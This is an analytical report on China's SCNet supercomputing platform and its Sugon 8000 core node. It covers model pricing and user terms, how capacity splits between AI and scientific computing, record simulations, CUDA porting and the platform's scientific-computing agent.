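Customers with a key can query the current list of models, which gives each model's name and owner, without using tokens, according to SCNet's *模型查询(Model)*. The August sale included the GLM-5 series. That month, *scnet-token-plan* (2026), from the automated tracker modelcompare.dev, listed Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro in the Token Plan. In November, new users could also get a discount on ByteDance's video generator, Seedance 2.5, according to 袁.

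Published counts of models vary widely. SCNet advertises "hundreds" of open models on its AI page. Li told 中国证券报 that Sugon's new machine was serving more than 400 models online, and in August 钛媒体 reported that the platform had adapted and optimised over 1,800 open models. Engineers can adapt a model without keeping it running for customers, so the last figure isn't a count of models available to call.

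The "unlimited" offer in November was narrower than it sounds. It applied to the client, so it wouldn't necessarily have helped a company that wanted to build SCNet's models into its own product. 袁 describes it as a scheme for research tasks in fields such as materials and medicine. Neither 袁 nor 赵 mentions a guaranteed speed. The user agreement also forbids customers to overload the servers or "maliciously" occupy them, which gives the operator grounds to cut off very heavy users.

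The agreement contains no general guarantee of speed or uptime, though individual services can have their own terms. The company accepts no liability for power cuts, network failures or announced maintenance. The agreement also forbids customers to make money from the platform's products and services without permission, so a start-up would be wise to get written permission before building a business on cheap tokens.

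赵 reported in June that the platform had encryption and risk controls covering the whole process, but gave no technical details. In the agreement, the company promises not to use, copy or publish work whose intellectual property belongs to a customer unless the customer consents. The agreement doesn't mention prompts or model training, and it refers customers to a separate privacy statement for personal information. A prompt containing unpublished measurements may not count as intellectual property, so researchers with sensitive data need a clearer commitment.

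The content rules largely follow Chinese law. They ban state secrets, pornography, gambling, "feudal superstition", cryptocurrency mining, and political or news content that breaks state rules. The operator added a section on AI-generated content in September 2025, the month China's labelling rules for such content took effect. The platform puts a visible label on generated text, images, audio and video, and adds a hidden label identifying the provider to the file's metadata. It keeps logs so that content can be traced. Users may not remove either label and must declare any AI-generated material they upload.

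## How much of the platform serves AI and how much serves scientific computing

Neither Sugon nor the platform appears to have published how SCNet's capacity divides between AI and scientific computing. Measuring the split would require a year's card-hours and core-hours for each type of work, including the card-hours used to serve the model calls SCNet sells. Hardware totals can't replace these figures, because the same card can run simulations and train models at different times.

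The closest available figure comes from Bu Jingde, Sugon's chief engineer for high-end computing. *从“算得快”到“算得准又用得上”* (卢, 2026) reports him saying that over 40% of the applications on Sugon 8000, the machine at the core node, need both scientific and AI computing. This is a share of applications, so a program that ran once for an hour counts as much as one that runs every day. Bu didn't say how the rest divide between the two.

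### Why job counts are a poor guide

By 12 September 2026 users had completed over 270 million jobs, with a daily average above 300,000 and a peak above one million, according to 钛媒体's summary of Cao's speech. The peak was for a single day, as 人民網日本語版's *国家スパコンインターネット、1日平均ジョブ数が30万件突破* (2026) makes clear. The platform had been open for 884 days by then:

270 million jobs ÷ 884 days ≈ 305,000 jobs per day

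So the "daily average" may be an average since the launch rather than the current pace. In October, *国家超算互联网十大前沿应用在深发布* (赵, 2026) gave a total of 288 million. Compared with the "over 270 million" reported 37 days earlier, that is an increase of up to 18 million, or about 490,000 a day. If the earlier total was actually 279 million, the pace could be half that.

Sugon 8000 alone was handling over 150,000 jobs a day shortly after its launch in July, according to 日照新闻网's *曙光8000上线首周即需求爆满，国产十万卡AI基础设施进入规模应用* (2026). The same article describes the machine as fully loaded. Its 100,000 cards can supply 2.4 million card-hours a day, which would be about 16 card-hours per job. A simulation that holds 90,000 cards for one hour uses as many card-hours as about 5,600 average jobs, but it counts as one job, as does a one-minute test or a month of training. It is also unclear whether a call to a hosted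 model counts as a job.

日照新闻网 also reports that jobs don't queue even at full load. That is hard to believe, since a new job on a full machine has to wait or displace another.

### Scientific work at Zhengzhou

According to Ma, the core node's cluster is the largest in China dedicated to "AI for science", which means AI models that help with research problems such as finding new drugs and materials. In September, Sugon's Jiang Dandong listed three large simulations on the node, 赵 reported.

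One simulation used 90,000 cards to follow 3.16 trillion atoms, enough for a cube of silicon about 4 micrometres wide. Such a program repeatedly calculates the force on every atom and moves each one slightly. Jiang described the accuracy as that of density functional theory, a standard way to approximate how electrons behave, which is far too slow to apply directly to trillions of atoms. This was probably the run that *国之重器！它“大尺度”支撑起十大世界级科研应用* (赵, 2026) attributes to MatPL, a machine-learned force field, which learns from quantum calculations on small groups of atoms and then predicts the forces in a large system. In that article Bu gave the size as 3.6 trillion atoms, so there may have been a later, larger run, or one of the figures may be wrong.

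Another run used 88,000 cards for a direct simulation of turbulence, which calculates even the small eddies instead of estimating their average effect. Its grid had 328 trillion points. The node's cards have 64 GB of memory each, according to *A HIP-Compatible Accelerator Backend for Fourier-Bessel Particle-in-Cell Simulations on CPU/DCU Heterogeneous Clusters* (2026). If all 88,000 cards were of this type, they could hold only about 17 bytes per grid point, while the three components of velocity take 24 bytes at 64-bit precision. The team therefore probably stored some numbers at lower precision or kept part of the data in the servers' main memory.

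The third run simulated the 86 billion neurons of a human brain. The program updates each neuron and passes its signals along synapses to other neurons. Sugon rounds the number up to 100 billion and calls the model a world first, but *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper on brain simulation with a different supercomputer, cites an earlier model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. The Fudan University model on Sugon 8000 has about 100 trillion synapses, according to 卢.

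The atom and turbulence runs each took up about nine-tenths of the node, leaving little for AI customers while they lasted. Over 20 applications have run on the full system, according to *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (Wang and Ma, 2026). But Jiang didn't say how long his three runs took. A ten-hour run on 90,000 cards would use about 0.1% of the node's card-hours for a year, so the record runs that get most of the news coverage can still be a small share of the machine's use.

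In October, Sugon presented ten showcase applications. Most of the large runs used 40,000 to 90,000 cards. The applications included simulations of the universe's evolution with about 4 trillion dark-matter particles, ocean currents at 1 km resolution, and rocket exhaust on 6.77 trillion grid cells. None was a language model, but Sugon announced them at a high-performance computing conference, where scientific examples were the natural choice.

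### A prize-winning calculation that is both

On 19 November a calculation on Sugon 8000 won the Gordon Bell Prize, according to 第一财经's *问鼎戈登·贝尔奖 曙光8000实现超算应用新突破* (2026). The winners came from the University of Science and Technology of China, several institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and other bodies, including the research centre that Sugon's chairman heads. They studied the iron-molybdenum cofactor, a cluster of atoms in the enzyme that lets some bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia.

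*中国异构计算何以“顶天立地”？* (智东西, 2026) reports that the calculation covered 113 electrons in 76 orbitals. Each orbital can hold two electrons, so there are more than 10³⁵ possible arrangements, far too many to list. The team used a neural network to represent the electrons' quantum state. Such methods repeatedly sample arrangements, estimate the energy and adjust the network's parameters to lower it. This is training in the same sense as for a language model, but it uses the equations of physics instead of text.

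The run is therefore hard to classify, because it applies a method and 16-bit arithmetic from AI to a question from chemistry. It would count as science in a breakdown by customer, but might count as AI in a breakdown by type of computation.

### Evidence of AI training and inference

Sugon's strongest evidence for AI use comes from Li Bin's July interview with 中国证券报. He said leading Chinese model companies had fully pretrained a language model, a "semantic model" and a world model on about 10,000 of the machine's cards. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of training. A world model predicts how an environment will change. Li did not name the companies or the models.

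Public evidence of a named large language model trained on SCNet is hard to find. 师 and 郭 mention 坤枢, a large model for geology, but they credit it to Zhengzhou's older supercomputing centre and don't say it was trained through SCNet. *A HIP-Compatible Accelerator Backend* reports results from Sugon 8000, but it is about simulating plasma.

The public record probably understates AI training, so this gap doesn't show that AI companies stay away. Scientists normally name the computer they used when they publish, while a company may prefer to keep its suppliers secret, especially when the supplier is under US export restrictions.

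In September Jiang also said SCNet had supplied half of China's leading carmakers with computing to train AI for vehicles and self-driving systems, and had helped bring over 100 AI applications into use in fields such as finance and medicine. He didn't name the carmakers or define "leading". His count also doesn't distinguish a company that rented eight cards for a week from one that trained its whole driving system on the platform.

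Engineers had adapted over 400 large models and world models to the core node by July, according to the technology site 快科技 (*国家超算互联网核心节点正式上线：可提供超过10万卡国产AI算力*, 2026). By October the whole platform had over 1,900 open models, but neither count measures how much customers use the models.

Li also estimated that Sugon 8000 could meet 5–10% of China's demand for tokens if it ran only inference. National use was 140 trillion tokens a day in March, according to 大象新闻's *依托国家超算互联网核心节点 筑牢数智河南底座* (2026). At that rate, each card would have to process about 800 to 1,600 tokens per second, which is plausible for a mixture of large and small models. At 4 yuan per card-hour, the tokens would cost 0.7 to 1.4 yuan per million, well above SCNet's promotional prices. Li didn't say how much of the machine currently runs inference.

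### One machine for high and low precision

Many computing centres keep separate machines for science and AI. Sugon 8000 has no such partitions and handles everything from 64-bit arithmetic down to 8-bit integers, according to *国内首个十万卡AI超集群“曙光8000”来了* (陈, 2026). Bu says the chips support the different precisions, and that Sugon designed the network, storage and scheduling as one system.

This suits work such as the simulation with a machine-learned force field. Researchers can run precise calculations, train a model on the results and use it in a larger simulation without moving the data to another cluster. It also lets the split between science and AI change from day to day. But circuits for 64-bit arithmetic take up space on a chip and do little for language models, so a customer who only trains those models may get more from a card designed purely for AI.

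Sugon's ScaleFabric network connects the cards using RDMA (remote direct memory access), which lets one server read or write another's memory without going through that server's processor. Li told 中国证券报 that the network has an end-to-end delay of 0.9 microseconds and a link speed of 400 Gbit/s, and can connect over 110,000 cards in one subnetwork. A brain simulation depends heavily on the short delay because neurons exchange many small messages. Training a large language model depends more on bandwidth because the cards exchange large corrections.

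### Moving software to Chinese cards

Most AI and much scientific software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its cards. 快科技 describes the core node as fully compatible with CUDA. In practice, DCU programmers use the DCU Toolkit (DTK), which supports HIP, a programming interface from AMD that closely resembles CUDA. They can often convert CUDA code to HIP easily, but they have to recompile and retest it.

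In a user's 2024 notes, *曙光超算互联网平台SCNet之国产异构加速卡DCU*, PyTorch's check for a CUDA device returned true, although the card was a DCU. Many programs begin with that check, so they can start without changes. But versions of PyTorch that hadn't been adapted for the DCU didn't use the card at all. Software packages also conflicted, and the user recommended installing them without their dependencies. DTK gets a new version every April and October, each with its own set of adapted packages, so updating one part of a project can mean replacing several others.

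He Mujun, the president of SCNet's operator, said in October that research teams don't need to rewrite their code for the platform. But the same article by 赵 reports that engineers and users had worked together to move, tune and test code for nearly 1,000 applications. He Mujun may have meant that customers don't have to adapt their code alone.

In China Daily's *China unveils software platform to boost use of homegrown supercomputing chips* (2026), Wang Yangang, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, called software the weak link in Chinese supercomputing and CUDA a "deep moat". Wang led work with Sugon and others on a set of tools that includes an automatic translator for CUDA code. The developers report that the translator does in about 30 minutes what would take an engineer 10 hours. They also report a 71% success rate, so nearly three in ten conversions would still need an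 engineer. They plan to connect the tools to SCNet.

### What a large training run needs

A company planning to train a large model would want to know how many tokens per second the cluster processes on a familiar model, what fraction of the chips' theoretical speed it reaches, and how often failures stop a run. Failures become more frequent as the cluster grows. If each card failed once every five years on average, 10,000 cards would have a failure about every 4.4 hours, and 100,000 would have one about every 26 minutes. After each failure, the run has to resume from its last saved state, so fast storage is also important.

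Sugon's launch statements include none of these training figures. Li admitted in July that no large model could yet run on 100,000 cards, and that a model's performance would be hard to improve even with all of them.

Outsiders have checked some relevant parts of the system. The Gordon Bell judges assessed the winning chemistry work, which kept 94.9% of its efficiency when scaled from one card to 45,000, according to 智东西. This was a weak-scaling test, where the total work grows with the number of cards, and it is good evidence that the network can support a very large job. But neural networks for quantum chemistry are usually much smaller than language models, so the cards have fewer parameters to exchange. Sugon's storage system also came first in two categories of the IO500, an international ranking of storage speed, 陈 reports.

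Comparisons of the cards themselves are less useful. The plasma paper compares the node's Hygon BW1000 card with Nvidia's V100, which came out in 2017. For other Hygon cards, even basic specifications can be uncertain. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) found public figures of both 896 and 1,200 GB/s for the K100-AI's memory bandwidth. The difference matters for inference, because a card often spends more time reading a model's parameters than doing arithmetic with them. The similarly named K100 has about an eighth of the K100-AI's speed at 16-bit precision, so a buyer needs the exact model name.

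### The scientific-computing agent

In December 2025 the platform launched an agent for scientific computing. A researcher describes a problem in ordinary language, and the agent does the rest. Jiang's example was a request for the drag coefficient of a car. From the description in Xinhua's *China Launches Scientific-Computing Agent for Supercomputing Network* (2025), the process would look roughly like this:

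1. A language model splits the request into tasks, such as preparing the car's shape, setting the air speed and calculating the flow.
2. The agent chooses a simulation package and finds computing power for it.
3. The package runs the simulation, with the same equations that an engineer would use.
4. The agent analyses the results and writes a report.

Xinhua reported that the agent could do a day's work in about an hour, supported nearly 100 common types of scientific task and had access to more than 120 specialised knowledge bases. The agent probably saves most of that time on setting up the simulation and writing the report, because a language model can't finish a ten-hour flow calculation in one hour on the same cores.

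The launch report doesn't describe a test behind these claims. The closest published result is for a different agent, Agent-HiReFlow, which belongs to Wang's set of tools. It completed a 10-million-cell simulation of hypersonic flow in about an hour, according to China Daily. This is a single case, and the article doesn't compare it with an experiment.

It is also more important to test accuracy than speed. An agent that picks an unsuitable turbulence model or too coarse a grid can still produce a tidy report with the wrong drag coefficient, and a user without training in fluid dynamics may not notice. A good test would give the agent problems with known answers, such as the drag of cars already tested in a wind tunnel, and count how often it gets them right without help.

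The agent also makes it harder to divide SCNet's use between AI and science. The language model's use is measured in tokens and the simulation's in core-hours or card-hours, and the simulation may account for nearly all the computing. The operator could record the whole request as AI because an agent handled it, or as science because the question was scientific. It could also split the request into several jobs, which would raise the job count but not the amount of research.
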